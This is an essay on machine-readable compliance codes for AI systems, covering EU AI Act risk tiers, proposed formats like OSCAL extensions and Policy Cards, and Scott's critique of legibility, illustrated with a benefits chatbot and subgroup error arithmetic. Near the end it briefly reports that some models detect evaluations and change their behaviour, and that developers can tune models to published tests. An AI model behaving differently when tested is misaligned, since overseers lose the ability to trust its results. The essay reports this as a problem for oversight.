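# What Standardized Compliance Categories Fail to Capture About AI System Behaviour

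## How an AI system's behaviour becomes a compliance code

Governments and standards bodies now set rules for artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and somebody has to show that a given system meets them. People mostly do this with documents such as test reports, risk registers and signed declarations. In 2025 and 2026, a number of engineers proposed something more compact, a set of labels that software can read, so that a purchasing system or network gateway could check an AI product's compliance without a person reading the documents.

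A regulator, an assessor or an AI system's maker assigns the system to a compliance category, a standard class such as "high-risk" or "conformant", under a rule or standard. One program passes that category to another as a status code, a short value from a fixed list. Status codes can also report the outcome of a single event, such as a refused payment. A machine-readable scheme is the published format that names the fields and lets programs read, compare and act on compliance information without a human reader. Each code should have an evidence record containing the tests, logs, documents and judgements from which somebody derived it. The appeal of this arrangement is legibility, the political scientist James C. Scott's word for making something simple and uniform enough to administer from a distance.

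### One chatbot, five steps

Suppose a city's benefits office runs a chatbot that answers questions about housing support. The office and its numbers are invented, but the example follows the usual process for turning an AI system's behaviour into a compliance code.

The chatbot holds 40,000 conversations in a month. It explains deadlines, lists the documents to bring, and occasionally tells people that they probably do not qualify. Some of those people never apply, but the office's transcripts don't show this, so that effect of the chatbot is missing from the record before any testing starts.

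The second step is tests and logs. Testers write 500 questions with reference answers, put the questions to the chatbot and mark 460 of its replies correct. The evidence record is fairly rich because it holds every question and reply, but it doesn't capture how real claimants write. They may use half-sentences, mix two problems together, or ask again because the first answer confused them.

Then an assessor judges the result against a rule. Suppose the rule requires 90 per cent of answers to be correct, and the chatbot passes with 92 per cent. But 24 of its 40 wrong answers came from the 50 questions about self-employed claimants, so it was right only 52 per cent of the time for that group and more than 96 per cent of the time for everyone else. The rule doesn't cover this difference, but the assessor notices it and adds a paragraph explaining the concern to the report.

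At the fourth step, the assessor's software writes the code `satisfied`, which leaves out both the two-point margin and the paragraph. Finally, a neighbouring council's purchasing program finds `satisfied` and adds the chatbot to the products that staff may buy. If the code had been `not-satisfied`, the program would have blocked the purchase. A deployment program could use the same code to decide whether to switch the chatbot on. Unless somebody has written a rule to check them, the decision does not take into account the date of the test, the chatbot's version or the council's own population, which may include many more self-employed people.

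None of the five steps is a mistake. No buyer can read 40,000 transcripts, and a purchasing program needs a value it can compare. Most of the lost detail is still in the evidence record, but it isn't available at the point of decision.

### The European categories

The most consequential compliance categories for AI come from the European Union's AI Act. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview sets out four levels of risk. Unacceptable risk covers nine banned practices, including social scoring. High risk covers uses such as CV-sorting, credit scoring and certain systems that control access to essential public services. Limited risk brings transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine, and minimal risk brings no specific duties. Eight of the bans have applied since February 2025, and the ninth, on "nudification" apps and similar systems, since 2 December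 2026. Most of the remaining rules took effect on 2 August 2026, but the National Law Review reported that an amendment in force since 27 July moved the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. For AI inside regulated products such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. AKOS's *digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a notice from the Slovenian communications regulator, notes that the delay does not affect the transparency duty for systems that deal directly with people. The benefits chatbot must therefore already disclose that it is a machine. It is probably limited-risk if it only explains the rules to claimants, but would very likely be high-risk if it assessed who qualifies. Providers initially make that classification themselves.

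Alongside these categories for systems, there is also one for the organisation. In July 2026 BSI, the UK's national standards body, published BS EN 18286:2026, a standard for the quality management system that the Act requires of anyone who provides high-risk AI. BSI's *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026) says the standard gives a "presumption of conformity", meaning that authorities presume a provider who follows it complies with the law. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, explains that this presumption applies only to harmonised standards published in the EU's Official Journal, and only for the requirements the standard covers. According to the briefing, one harmonised standard has been published so far, in October 2026, on quality management, and the others are still in development. A provider can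 therefore have a recognised way to show that its procedures are in order well before it has one to show that its chatbot is accurate.

### What the proposed formats contain

Neither the Act nor the new standard supplies a file format, so several proposals try to provide one. *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (Cilla Ugarte, Patricio Guisado and colleagues, 2026) builds on the most established base. It extends OSCAL, the Open Security Controls Assessment Language, a format from the US standards institute NIST that the American government's cloud-security programme, FedRAMP, already requires. In OSCAL a "control" is one checkable requirement. The proposal adds 16 properties to it.

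| What the properties settle | Property names | Values |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | `metric_key`, `operator`, `threshold`, `target_type` | a named metric; a comparison such as `>=`; a number; system, dataset or model |
| When and how | `lifecycle_phase`, `evaluation_method`, `evaluation_window` | training, validation, monitoring or incident; automated, manual or hybrid; per-run, periodic or sliding |
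| How serious, and what follows | `severity`, `enforcement_mode` | a level such as high; monitor, warn or block |
| Which risk and policy lie behind it | `risk_id`, `treatment_id`, `policy_id`, `objective_id` | identifiers such as `R-042` |
| Why the limit is where it is | `threshold_justification`, `risk_acceptance_criteria`, `stakeholder_consultation_ref` | a written reason or a reference |

A program computes the metric, compares it with the threshold and records a finding of `satisfied` or `not-satisfied`. On a failure, `monitor` only logs the result, `warn` sends an alert and `block` stops the run. The software also opens a remediation item.

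Cilla Ugarte and colleagues tried this on two systems. One was a credit-scoring model trained on a public dataset of 1,000 German loan applicants, with five controls. Four passed. The fifth, which compared outcomes between age groups, scored 0.286 where the policy required more than 0.50, and would have halted training if it had been set to `block`. The developers then reweighted the data to even out outcomes between men and women. Accuracy was 0.795 and the remaining gender gap was 0.012, but the age problem remained because the correction had only addressed gender. The results also list a ratio of 0.818 between the sexes before training, which passes the threshold of 0.80, but the group rates of 35.16 and 27.68 per cent give a ratio of 0.787, which would fail. The paper doesn't reconcile the two ratios, and a program that received only the pass could not detect the discrepancy.

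The other system was a downloaded model that marks 105 anatomical structures in CT scans. Checks by age and gender produced 37 rows of results in the same format. This supports the claim that one format can serve very different systems, though the paper doesn't report any of the scores. OSCAL is an adopted security standard, but its extension to AI comes from a preprint whose lead author founded the company that develops the software. The paper also leaves tests on language models for future work, so no one has tried the extension on a system like the benefits chatbot.

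*Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025), a single-author research proposal, covers AI agents, which are systems that take actions such as making payments. A Policy Card is a file with ten required sections that accompanies an agent and sets out what it may do. The older "model cards" describe how a model performed in tests and are not binding. Each rule in a Policy Card names a subject, an action, a resource, a condition and an `effect`, which must be `allow`, `deny` or `require_escalation`. In the banking example, the agent may pay up to 2,000 to a familiar payee if the customer's identity check has passed and the risk score is below 0.70. At 0.70 or above it must escalate to a supervisor, and a sanctions match means `deny`. In the medical example, the agent may suggest how urgent a case is, but the effect for any attempt to issue a diagnosis is always `deny`. A validator can block the deployment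 of an agent whose card is incomplete or inconsistent, but it does not check whether the agent obeys the card.

The AI risk manifest proposed by Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, is closer to a nutrition label. Their worked example, for a system that ranks job applicants, includes a `tier` of `high_risk`, a fairness measure called `equal_opportunity_diff` with a value of 0.04 against a threshold of 0.05, and figures for energy use. A `known_gaps` field records in ordinary words that applicants with non-traditional education are under-represented in the data. The file carries a digital signature, which guarantees that nobody altered the figures after signing. Wasi and colleagues note that the signature cannot guarantee that the developer ran a fair test in the first place, so they rely on outside auditors to re-run the evaluation. The manifest is also a proposal, made in a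 position paper at a machine-learning conference, and under the paper's timetable formal ratification by a standards body is at most four to five years away.

A fourth design attaches codes to each answer. *Context Relay Protocol (CRP)* (Vidiniotis, 2026) defines 58 HTTP headers for AI, which are short lines of metadata sent with web requests and responses. An earlier scheme for coding websites' privacy policies, P3P, fared badly. `CRP-Compliance-EU-AI-Act` can be `UNACCEPTABLE`, `HIGH`, `LIMITED` or `MINIMAL`. If it is `UNACCEPTABLE`, the gateway between user and model must withhold the answer and return error 451, "Unavailable For Legal Reasons". The gateway must send `UNKNOWN` for an unregistered system, although the draft doesn't list that as a permitted value. `CRP-Safety-Hallucination-Risk` grades how likely an answer is to contain invented material. The gateway combines four weighted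 signals: whether the claims trace back to supplied sources (0.35), whether they reproduce those sources accurately (0.25), whether the sources logically support the answer (0.25), and how specific the claims are (0.15). After adjustments for regulatory context, a score of 0.70 or more is graded `CRITICAL`, 0.45 or more `HIGH`, 0.20 or more `MEDIUM`, and anything lower `LOW`. The gateway also withholds `CRITICAL` answers if the client's policy requires it.

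These headers have the weakest standing of the four designs. They are defined in an Internet-Draft, a working paper that any individual may submit to the internet's main standards body. The draft was due to expire after six months, on 25 November 2026. In a message to the HTTP working group that May, Vidiniotis (2026) was still asking whether to seek adoption by a group at all. *AI Content Disclosure Header* (Abaris, 2025), an earlier and much simpler draft, proposed a single header whose `mode` could be `none`, `ai-modified`, `ai-originated` or `machine-generated`. It was due to expire in November 2025, and Abaris told recipients never to base security decisions on the header because nothing authenticates its value.

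### Organisation, system and event

These codes describe different things, though they are easy to confuse. A certificate under BS EN 18286 concerns an organisation's procedures. The AI Act's risk class, a manifest and an OSCAL finding such as `satisfied` concern a system, usually for a stated use. A hallucination grade or an `allow` concerns one event. The benefits office could have exemplary procedures and still run a chatbot that misinforms the self-employed, and a chatbot with excellent average results can still give one ruinous answer.

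Vidiniotis's headers put all three on a single web response. `CRP-Compliance-ISO-42001` lists items from an international standard for how organisations manage AI, `CRP-Compliance-EU-AI-Act` repeats the class of the registered system, and only `CRP-Safety-Hallucination-Risk` grades the answer itself. The draft states that the AI Act value comes from the system's registration and not from the response alone, but a program that reads `MINIMAL` on an answer could easily treat it as a rating of that answer. Wasi and colleagues raise the same difficulty about their favourite precedent, the information-security standard ISO 27001. That standard covers how a company works, while a manifest has to cover how a model behaves, which can differ on inputs that nobody tested at certification.

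### The case for standard codes

The argument for these formats starts with the failings of current practice. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues describe compliance as slide decks and hand-written reports with no connection to the code that trains the model, so that when an auditor asks for proof, the evidence is six months old. If the training software writes the record as it runs, the record matches the current model, and developers learn of failures while they can still fix them. Regulators could use software to process more results than any staff could read. Speed is essential for agents, because a rule against paying a sanctioned party is useless unless it is applied before the money moves.

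Lower cost is the reason most likely to persuade companies. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues cite a 40 to 70 per cent reduction in compliance costs from earlier regulatory technology, though they measured no such saving for AI. Mavračić expects work to be divided better, with compliance specialists writing the card and engineers only having to make the system conform to it, without interpreting the law. Wasi and colleagues identify duplication as the main expense, which falls hardest on small firms that have to prepare a different file for each jurisdiction. This complaint seems fair. They also forecast that free software will bring the cost of producing a manifest close to zero.

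A common format also lets a buyer compare the energy use of two systems, provided that both developers disclose the hardware and workload behind their figures, as the proposal requires. Fairness is harder to compare because it has several incompatible definitions. Wasi and colleagues don't choose between them, but would have each developer name the measure, define the groups and report the value. A buyer could then at least tell when two numbers are not comparable, which most current documentation doesn't allow.

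The hope for recognition across borders rests on the same idea. One model can be high-risk in one country and low-risk in another. A shared format standardises only the evidence, so two regulators can apply different thresholds to the same reported number. A single OSCAL file can also refer to the AI Act, NIST's voluntary risk framework and the international management standard. Wasi and colleagues think such a format could spread without a treaty. They point to the software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of a program's components, which became a de facto requirement after the US government wrote it into its purchasing rules. They answer the objection that standards lag behind the technology by proposing separate modules that can change at different speeds. In response to the concern that standards favour large incumbents, they argue that the present patchwork already does.

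Proponents also answer the losses in the chatbot example by pointing out that a code can come with references to the evidence behind it. OSCAL findings link to the measured values and the associated risk, manifests carry fingerprints of audit reports, and Vidiniotis provides a header, `CRP-Provenance-Report-URI`, containing only the address of the full evidence for a given answer. Under such a scheme, a buyer who saw the word `satisfied` could follow a link to the assessor's paragraph about self-employed claimants.

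## The case against administrative simplification, and the replies

A link of this kind lets readers find the assessor's paragraph, but the purchasing program still acts on the word `satisfied`, and so will most people who rely on the program. Whether that matters is an old question about government. The best-known treatment is Scott's book *Seeing Like a State* (1998), which developed the idea of legibility and tried to explain why so many large state plans had gone wrong. He condensed part of the argument in *The Trouble with the View from Above* (2010), an essay for the online magazine Cato Unbound, which also published replies from several critics.

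The argument is that officials who govern from a distance need uniform categories and choose them to suit their own purposes. Those categories may omit what sustains the thing being governed. Once a category carries power, people change the world to fit it. A scheme can therefore succeed by its own measure while the thing it governs is failing.

### Roads, windows and trees

A small road in Connecticut joins the towns of Durham and Guilford. People in Durham call it the Guilford Road and people in Guilford call it the Durham Road, so residents of each town know from the name where the road goes, which is what they most want to know. Several other nearby towns also have a Durham Road. This doesn't trouble the residents, but an ambulance dispatcher who hears that somebody is bleeding on the Durham Road has to ask which one. On state maps the road is Route 77, and no other state road has that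 number. Scott acknowledges that the number could save the caller's life, even though it doesn't show where the road goes.

Surnames spread for a similar reason. When Florence tried to register its inhabitants and their wealth in 1427, a third of households in the city declared a second name, compared with a fifth in the secondary towns and a tenth in the countryside. Tax officials needed the names because, unlike villagers, they didn't already know who everyone was.

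Scott's account of German forestry shows most clearly how purposes shape categories. In eighteenth-century Prussia and Saxony, foresters worked for princes who wanted revenue, so they counted timber and firewood. They sorted trees into five size classes, used the geometry of cones to estimate the wood in each class, and counted the trees of each class in a sample plot. They then used assumed growth rates to calculate how much they could cut every year without exhausting the supply. Their tables did not record the leaves that villagers fed to animals, the bark they used for medicine or the resin they collected, let alone insects and mosses.

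The foresters then planted forests that were easier to count. They cleared the underbrush and grew a single species, Norway spruce or Scotch pine, in straight rows of trees of the same age. Crews could manage such a forest with a few simple rules, and merchants could buy uniform logs. For nearly a century, yields were steady and costs were low, and the German method became the world standard. But the new trees depended on soil that the old forest had built up. The foresters had removed the underbrush and dead wood, which had supported the insects, birds and mammals that helped renew that soil. As the soil became depleted, growth declined steeply. The uniform stands were also more vulnerable to storms and disease, and later foresters spent heavily on fertilisers and pesticides and tried to bring back the missing animals.

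That good century deserves more attention than the collapse. The foresters measured the timber they cut each year but not the soil they were depleting, and their figures could still be accurate throughout. Another decade of good yields would have made them more confident but given them almost no information about the soil. The omission in "Route 77", by contrast, does no harm that anyone has noticed. Whether an omission is dangerous depends on how the thing being categorized works, and the categories don't contain that information.

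Links to evidence can easily repair some of the omissions in compliance codes, but they are less help with tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people use but cannot fully write down. Scott calls this *mētis*. As the economist J. Bradford DeLong summarises the argument in his review of Scott's book, *Seeing One's Intellectual Roots* (1999), such knowledge doesn't travel up a hierarchy in any useful form, so an organisation that works at all has to leave people on the spot some room to use it, even if their superiors pretend not to notice. A link can recover what the assessor wrote down, but not an experienced caseworker's sense that a claimant is asking the wrong question, unless the caseworker has managed to put it into words.

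Scott's example of people remaking the world is the French door and window tax of the late 1790s. An assessor could get a good estimate of a house's size by counting its openings from outside. Peasants responded by building and renovating houses with as few openings as possible. The government could recover the lost revenue by raising the rate, but the peasants still lacked light and air. Scott says that rural health suffered for more than a century, though his essay gives no figures. The peasants altered their houses to escape a category and the foresters altered the forest to fit one, so in both cases the thing being measured was no longer independent of the measurement.

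A scheme may fail the people who run it, or only the people who live under it. The princes' forests eventually failed their owners. Soviet collective farms, another of Scott's cases, were bad at producing food, but DeLong reports that Scott thought they served Stalin well enough. They let the state choose the crops, fix rural wages and take the grain. When a scheme fails only the people who live under it, the people in charge have little reason to find out.

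Scott chose his cases because they went wrong, so his history shows a plausible way for schemes to fail but not how often they do. DeLong asks why the book opens with German forests when it could have opened with English farming a century or so earlier, where systematic experiment and analysis had taught people which crop rotations and soil treatments would keep land productive. Careful measurement can discover what sustains a thing as well as overlook it.

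### The critics

DeLong's later reply, *Perhaps. And Sometimes* (2010), argues that a state that cannot find out what happens in a district cannot help to curb the strongmen who run it. In 542 the emperor Justinian complained that great landowners were hiring away soldiers he had trained and paid to guard the frontier. The landowners wanted them as private enforcers. A letter to one such landowner, Flavius Apion, survives from a tenant called Anoup, whose cattle had died and who owed 15 gold coins. Anoup was not a slave, but he called himself one and begged for mercy. DeLong's example also shows that protection requires much more than information, since Flavius Apion had at one time headed Justinian's own bureaucracy in the East, and records that incriminated him might have gone straight to him.

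Scott accepted most of this. In *Some Replies Markets Languages Law* (2010), he wrote that local practices often include oppression, and that legibility is a capacity whose worth depends on its use. He had already conceded in the original essay that any intervention requires legibility, whether the aim is to pay disability benefits or to watch political enemies. A benefits office cannot pay people without classifying them, so Scott's argument must be about who sets the categories and what happens when they are wrong, rather than against categories as such.

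In *Promiscuous, Productive Ideas* (2010), another economist, Donald Boudreaux, points out that a lender who has never met him can use his Social Security number to check whether he pays his debts. Standard names and measures let far more people trade with each other, and so specialise and spread their risks. The council that buys its neighbour's chatbot without retesting it is in a similar position to the lender. Boudreaux acknowledges that the same standard names also help predators to coordinate, including predatory officials. He can't say whether easier credit outweighs the costs he attributes to the Social Security system, and he suspects that private firms would have invented some identifier anyway, much as North American railways created standard time zones.

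The technology writer Timothy B. Lee argues in *Coordination vs. Coercion* (2010) that Scott's examples conflate standardisation with compulsion. Officials compelled people to take surnames and register land, and Lee thinks this compulsion, more than the standardisation, makes those projects distinctive. His counterexample is the internet, where nearly every computer had a unique 32-bit address and everyone used the same system for turning names into addresses. The American government funded the early network, but most of the growth came after privatisation in the 1990s, when millions of organisations joined because they wanted what was on it. Users could still keep several identities or decline to identify themselves.

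In a second post, *Of Hayek and Rubber Tomatoes* (2010), Lee adds that all large-scale cooperation discards some knowledge, so the useful questions are how much to discard and which parts. He is defending Friedrich Hayek, the economist who argued that central planners could never assemble the scattered knowledge of the people they planned for. Lee says that trade standards that ignore flavour give shoppers rubbery tomatoes, but also give some other firm the chance to sell better ones under a stricter standard, a chance that a state-imposed standard removes. DeLong had complained in his review that Scott was repeating Hayek with hardly an acknowledgement, but Scott and Hayek disagree about the remedy. As *Markets and Metis* (2024) explains, Hayek thought the price system indispensable, while Scott thought that capitalist markets simplify perversely too.

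Lee's reply bears most directly on machine-readable compliance, where several formats are competing and nobody has to adopt any of them. That may change, as the history of the software bill of materials suggests. A more basic difficulty is that Lee's remedy relies on the person harmed by an omission being able to notice it and go elsewhere. A shopper can do this by tasting the tomato, but a self-employed claimant whom the chatbot wrongly discourages may never learn that the answer was wrong, and she chose neither the chatbot nor the compliance code used to certify it.

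Private standards can also favour the people who apply them. In *AI as Social Technology* (2026), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi retell the history of grain grading in nineteenth-century Chicago. Grades let merchants trade grain without inspecting it, which helped all the honest ones. But the owners of the grain elevators, who bought from farmers, could mix just enough good grain into a poor batch to lift it into a grade that sold for a higher price. The farmers felt robbed and struggled to organise against a system that looked merely technical.

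Scott's answer to Lee was that coercion comes in degrees. He put the Dutch rulers of Batavia, on Java, at one end. They classified certain residents as "Chinese", although those people didn't describe themselves that way, and gave them their own courts, schools and headmen. After about 60 years the category had become a real identity. Language is at the other end, since speakers keep changing it regardless of what the academies say, and common law is somewhere between. The political theorist Jacob Levy pressed him to make the same distinctions when discussing markets, because a high price for land pushes its owner to sell, but not in the way that the Union Army pushed American Indians. On Scott's scale, the risk classes in the AI Act are much nearer the coercive end than a draft web header that nobody has to send, which is close to language.

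### From peasants to AI companies

Most of Scott's sympathy is with people who had good reason to hide from the tax collector. In AI regulation, the party officials want to examine is often a company with more money and technical staff than they have, and its position is closer to Flavius Apion's than to Anoup's. American courts, for example, use a commercial program called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) describes how the Wisconsin Supreme Court could not verify the program's method because it was a trade secret. The court allowed judges to use the scores with written warnings attached, but not as the deciding factor. Any reviewer with statistical training could have assessed the method if given access. Researchers found the program only marginally better than untrained volunteers, and journalists found that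 it wrongly flagged Black defendants as high-risk nearly twice as often. The secrecy benefited the vendor, while defendants had no practical way to contest their scores. So it would be a mistake to assume that obscurity protects the weak in AI regulation as it did in Scott's villages.

The argument also transfers awkwardly to AI because there may be nobody to ask about a large model. In the story of the Durham Road, somebody local knows more than the official, who could ask them. Farrell and Shalizi observe that the mathematics of language models is no mystery, but that a model's internal abstractions may not match any human concept. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes that auditors examine whether a developer's staff understand the research they have done with AI's help. Rehearsed or AI-generated answers would not count, and a company would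 fail if it had one critical gap. If the gap arose because someone had left, the company could pass on condition that a current team member learned the material. Such an audit would be useful only if people can work at the company without understanding its research.

This makes the forest a better comparison than the road. Scott calls the ecology of the old forest "poorly understood", and nothing in his account suggests that the villagers could have explained how it renewed the soil before the foresters changed it. Asking a resident solves the Durham problem, but it would not have saved the spruce. Somebody would have had to leave some old forest standing and compare it with the new forest, looking at more than timber. Similarly, developers as much as regulators have to keep testing an AI system for effects that its compliance category doesn't mention, because neither knows in advance what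 those effects are.

Rost argues that disclosure can overcome secrecy like that around COMPAS, but that even an overseer with a frontier model's weights and training logs still faces a system that can detect an evaluation and adjust its behaviour. Rost offers this as a hypothesis, based on one analyst's ratings of six arrangements. In that sample, the effect of more capable AI can't be separated from the effect of weaker institutions.

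Official records tend to leave out the local knowledge of people who work around an AI system. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) analysed all 409 entries in the AI register that Canada's federal government published in November 2025. The government's stated aims included efficiency and less duplication between departments, and the register's fields match those aims, covering each system's capabilities, data sources, status, developer and results. The register contains little about the discretion staff exercise over a system's output, the training they need or how they handle uncertain results. Das and colleagues did not observe anyone using the systems, so they can show what officials left out, but not that the omissions hurt anyone.

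Some of Scott's premises survive the replies better than others. DeLong and Boudreaux, if anything, strengthen the premise that uniform categories are needed. The Canadian register is good evidence that categories follow somebody's purposes, though in AI those purposes are often the industry's own, since it makes the first classifications and helps shape the proposed formats. The premise that an omission may be vital remains a warning, which people have to check for each kind of system. The premise about remaking the world probably applies more strongly to AI than it did to Prussia's forests, because a developer can tune a model to a published test and some models behave differently when they detect signs of one, whereas spruce trees could not respond to the foresters' census. Given these last two premises, a system could receive a run of `satisfied` codes while failing the people who use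 it, just as the timber tables were compatible with exhausted soil.

### Categories that algorithms derive from data

All of this assumes that a person draws up the categories in advance. An algorithm can instead derive them from data, and such categories might avoid the crudeness that Scott objected to. Farrell and Fourcade (2023) write in *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism* that machine learning strips away much less information than the old bureaucracies did. Netflix sorts its viewers into more than 2,000 "microcommunities", and a viewer's choices can move her between them or create a new one. Learned categories adjust as behaviour changes, and they can absorb some tacit knowledge. For example, a language model can pick up the social tone of a conversation from examples that nobody could have turned into rules.

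The improvement is real but partial, because an algorithm can only absorb know-how that has left traces in its data, and the claimants who gave up after talking to the benefits chatbot left none. Farrell and Shalizi add that developers train a model to do well on average, which means accepting worse results in rare situations in exchange for better ones in common situations. The model therefore does badly with small groups and new circumstances, and it may give no sign of this. The cases it blurs together differ from those an official would have blurred, and they can be harder to identify.

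Learned categories also serve the purposes of whoever owns them. A company decides what its algorithm should maximise. On social media that is usually the time people spend scrolling, and the resulting categories serve that goal just as the five classes of tree served the princes' revenue. Farrell and Fourcade think the feedback also becomes harder to see. French peasants knew about the window tax and could brick up a window. People whom an algorithm has grouped by their behaviour often don't know the group exists, so they cannot object to it or deliberately evade it, while the algorithm keeps reclassifying them according to how they react.

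Until the 1970s, American lenders openly used sex, race and marital status to make decisions, and "redlining", the practice of refusing loans across whole neighbourhoods, was visible on a map. After the law forbade this, lenders turned to individual risk scores, and later to machine learning on weak signals such as the average charge in an applicant's phone battery. The categories became much finer, but racial disparities did not necessarily disappear. Borrowers found them harder to detect, and harder to fight together, because no two borrowers had obviously received the same treatment.

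A regulator who thought "high-risk" too blunt could in principle replace it with a learned score, but would face the same trade-off. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses is crude, but a company can read it and argue that its product isn't on it, and a charity can argue that something is missing. Both would struggle to contest a score that shifts whenever new data arrive, and two identical chatbots might be classified differently because they were assessed a month apart. The score's extra detail might be lost anyway, since a program that has to act on it would probably reduce it to a grade first, as the proposed header for hallucination risk does.

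Learned categories look more useful earlier, when assessors are still searching for failures. Software that grouped the chatbot's test questions by content could have picked out the ones about self-employment even if no one had suspected a problem there. A person would then have to decide whether that group should have its own threshold, and publish the decision in a form that the chatbot's maker and the claimants could dispute.

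## What is lost when many behaviours share one code

A separate threshold for self-employed claimants would matter because a system can treat a small group very badly and still pass a single overall threshold. The smaller the group, the worse the system can treat it without failing.

### Two chatbots with the same average

Suppose the city's rule now requires that fewer than 2 per cent of a chatbot's answers are wrong, and that 2.5 per cent of claimants' questions are in a second language. System A gets 1.5 per cent of its answers wrong in either language. System B gets 1 per cent wrong in the main language and 21 per cent wrong in the second, which also averages 1.5 per cent (0.975 × 1 + 0.025 × 21). Both systems receive the code `satisfied`. Over a month of 40,000 questions, each gives about 600 wrong answers. A gives 15 of them to people using the second language, and B gives 210.

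A neighbouring council then buys on the strength of the code. What it gets depends on who lives there.

| Share of questions in the second language | Wrong answers from A | Wrong answers from B |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 5% | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| 30% | 1.5% | 7.0% |

B would fail the rule wherever the second language accounts for at least 5 per cent of questions. In a council where it accounts for 30 per cent, B gives more than four times as many wrong answers as A.

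The code is a many-to-one function of behaviour, so nobody can work back from the code to the behaviour. The behaviour here is a list of error rates, one for each group, and the code depends only on whether their weighted average is below 2 per cent. If a group supplies a share *w* of the test questions and the system makes no mistakes elsewhere, the rule allows that group any error rate below 2 per cent divided by *w*. A group with 2.5 per cent of the questions could have an error rate of just under 80 per cent, and a group with less than 2 per cent could get nothing but wrong answers.

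Anyone who read the evidence records could easily tell A from B. In a test of 2,000 questions, 50 would be in the second language. A would get about one of those wrong, and B 10 or 11.

Gaps like this occur in widely used products. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, put 2,100 multiple-choice questions about that day's BBC news to six commercial chatbots with web search enabled, over two weeks in February 2026. The questions came in equal numbers from BBC services in English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. The chatbots answered 88.1 per cent correctly overall. Accuracy was 88.9 to 91.3 per cent in five of the languages but 79.3 per cent in Hindi, the language in which each chatbot scored lowest.

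Four of the chatbots would have passed the benefits office's original rule of 90 per cent correct if it had applied to their overall scores. On the Hindi questions alone, only Gemini 3 Flash reaches that mark, at 90.0 per cent. Gemini 3 Pro scored 88.0, Grok 4 86.0 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet 82.0. The lower Hindi scores noticeably reduce the overall accuracy only because a sixth of the questions were in Hindi. If 2.5 per cent had been in Hindi, the overall accuracy would have been 89.6 per cent, compared with 89.9 with no Hindi questions.

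The chatbots wrote fluent Hindi, but they tended to find English sources that covered the same subject with different details. For example, a BBC Hindi article put Indians at 7 per cent of the world's merchant sailors, while English sources gave 10 to 12 per cent, and the chatbots answered from the English sources. Part of the gap arose because BBC Hindi carries more local news, which the chatbots handled worse in every language, though Suzgun and colleagues still found a gap when they compared questions on the same topic. Newer models have come out since February, so these exact scores will have changed. The general pattern persisted in October, when *CulturalRiddles* (2026) reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 solved 43 and 39 per cent of riddles from the eight hardest language communities, about half their overall rates.

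### How much a code can carry

Information theory measures information in bits. One bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A code with *k* possible values carries at most log₂ *k* bits, and carries that many only if all the values are equally common. A choice between `satisfied` and `not-satisfied` therefore carries at most 1 bit, the AI Act's four risk levels at most 2, and a five-grade scale at most about 2.32.

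Real schemes usually convey less information than their number of categories allows. *AILuminate* (2025) describes version 1.0 of a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, which gives AI systems one of five grades, from "Poor" to "Excellent". A system earns "Excellent" if no more than 0.1 per cent of its responses break the benchmark's rules, and no system came close when the benchmark was published. That left four grades in use, so a grade conveyed at most 2 bits of information about a system.

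When some values are more common than others, the average information is −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is the share of systems that receive each value. If 90 per cent of systems receive `satisfied` and 10 per cent receive `not-satisfied`, the average is about 0.47 bits, most of it from the failures. A buyer gains 3.32 bits from seeing `not-satisfied` but only 0.15 from seeing `satisfied`, because she already expected it. If 99 per cent of systems pass, the average drops to 0.08 bits. This is awkward for a regulator, because people learn less about a particular system from its pass as more systems comply.

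The evidence record holds far more information than the code. If a system gets 1.5 per cent of 2,000 questions wrong and the errors are independent, the list of right and wrong marks carries about 225 bits, not counting the content of the answers.

Bits measure how finely a message distinguishes between possibilities, not how much the distinction matters. One bit is enough for someone who only wants to know whether a product is banned, but too little when people with different needs rely on the same code. A buyer who wants to know whether a chatbot passes in each of ten languages is asking about 1,024 possible combinations of results. Identifying the right one may take as many as 10 bits, which is more than a single grade on a five-point scale can supply.

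### What a clean test proves

A code is often based on a test that found no failures. Suppose the office worries most about one dangerous mistake, such as telling a claimant that a deadline has passed when it hasn't. Testers ask 300 independent questions, and the system never makes that mistake.

If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of 300 clean answers in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 1 per cent. Any higher rate would produce at least one failure in more than 95 per cent of such tests, so statisticians call 1 per cent the 95 per cent upper bound. The clean test is therefore compatible with up to 10,000 failures in a million uses. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives approximately the same bound. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a reminder to surgeons, gives this shortcut, which the statistician Hanley described in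 1983.

The bound is an upper limit on the failure rate, not an estimate of it, and the true rate may well be zero. Lowering the bound to one failure in 10,000 uses takes about 30,000 tests without a failure, and lowering it to one in a million takes about 3 million.

A test without failures is much weaker evidence about small groups. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug safety, points out that the same rule applies to subgroups such as older patients. About eight of the office's 300 questions would be in the second language. Hanley's shortcut is too rough for so few questions, but the exact calculation gives an upper bound of 31 per cent on the failure rate. A system that failed 21 per cent of the time in that language would still pass all eight about 15 per cent of the time.

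All of this assumes that the tests are independent, which they often aren't. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024), which describes the forerunner of AILuminate, reports 43,090 test prompts made by combining 725 sentence fragments with 32 templates. If 43,090 independent prompts produced no failures, the upper bound would be about 0.007 per cent. But if all prompts built from the same fragment succeeded or failed together, there would effectively be only 725 tests, and the bound would be about 0.4 per cent, some 60 times higher. The right bound is presumably somewhere between these two figures.

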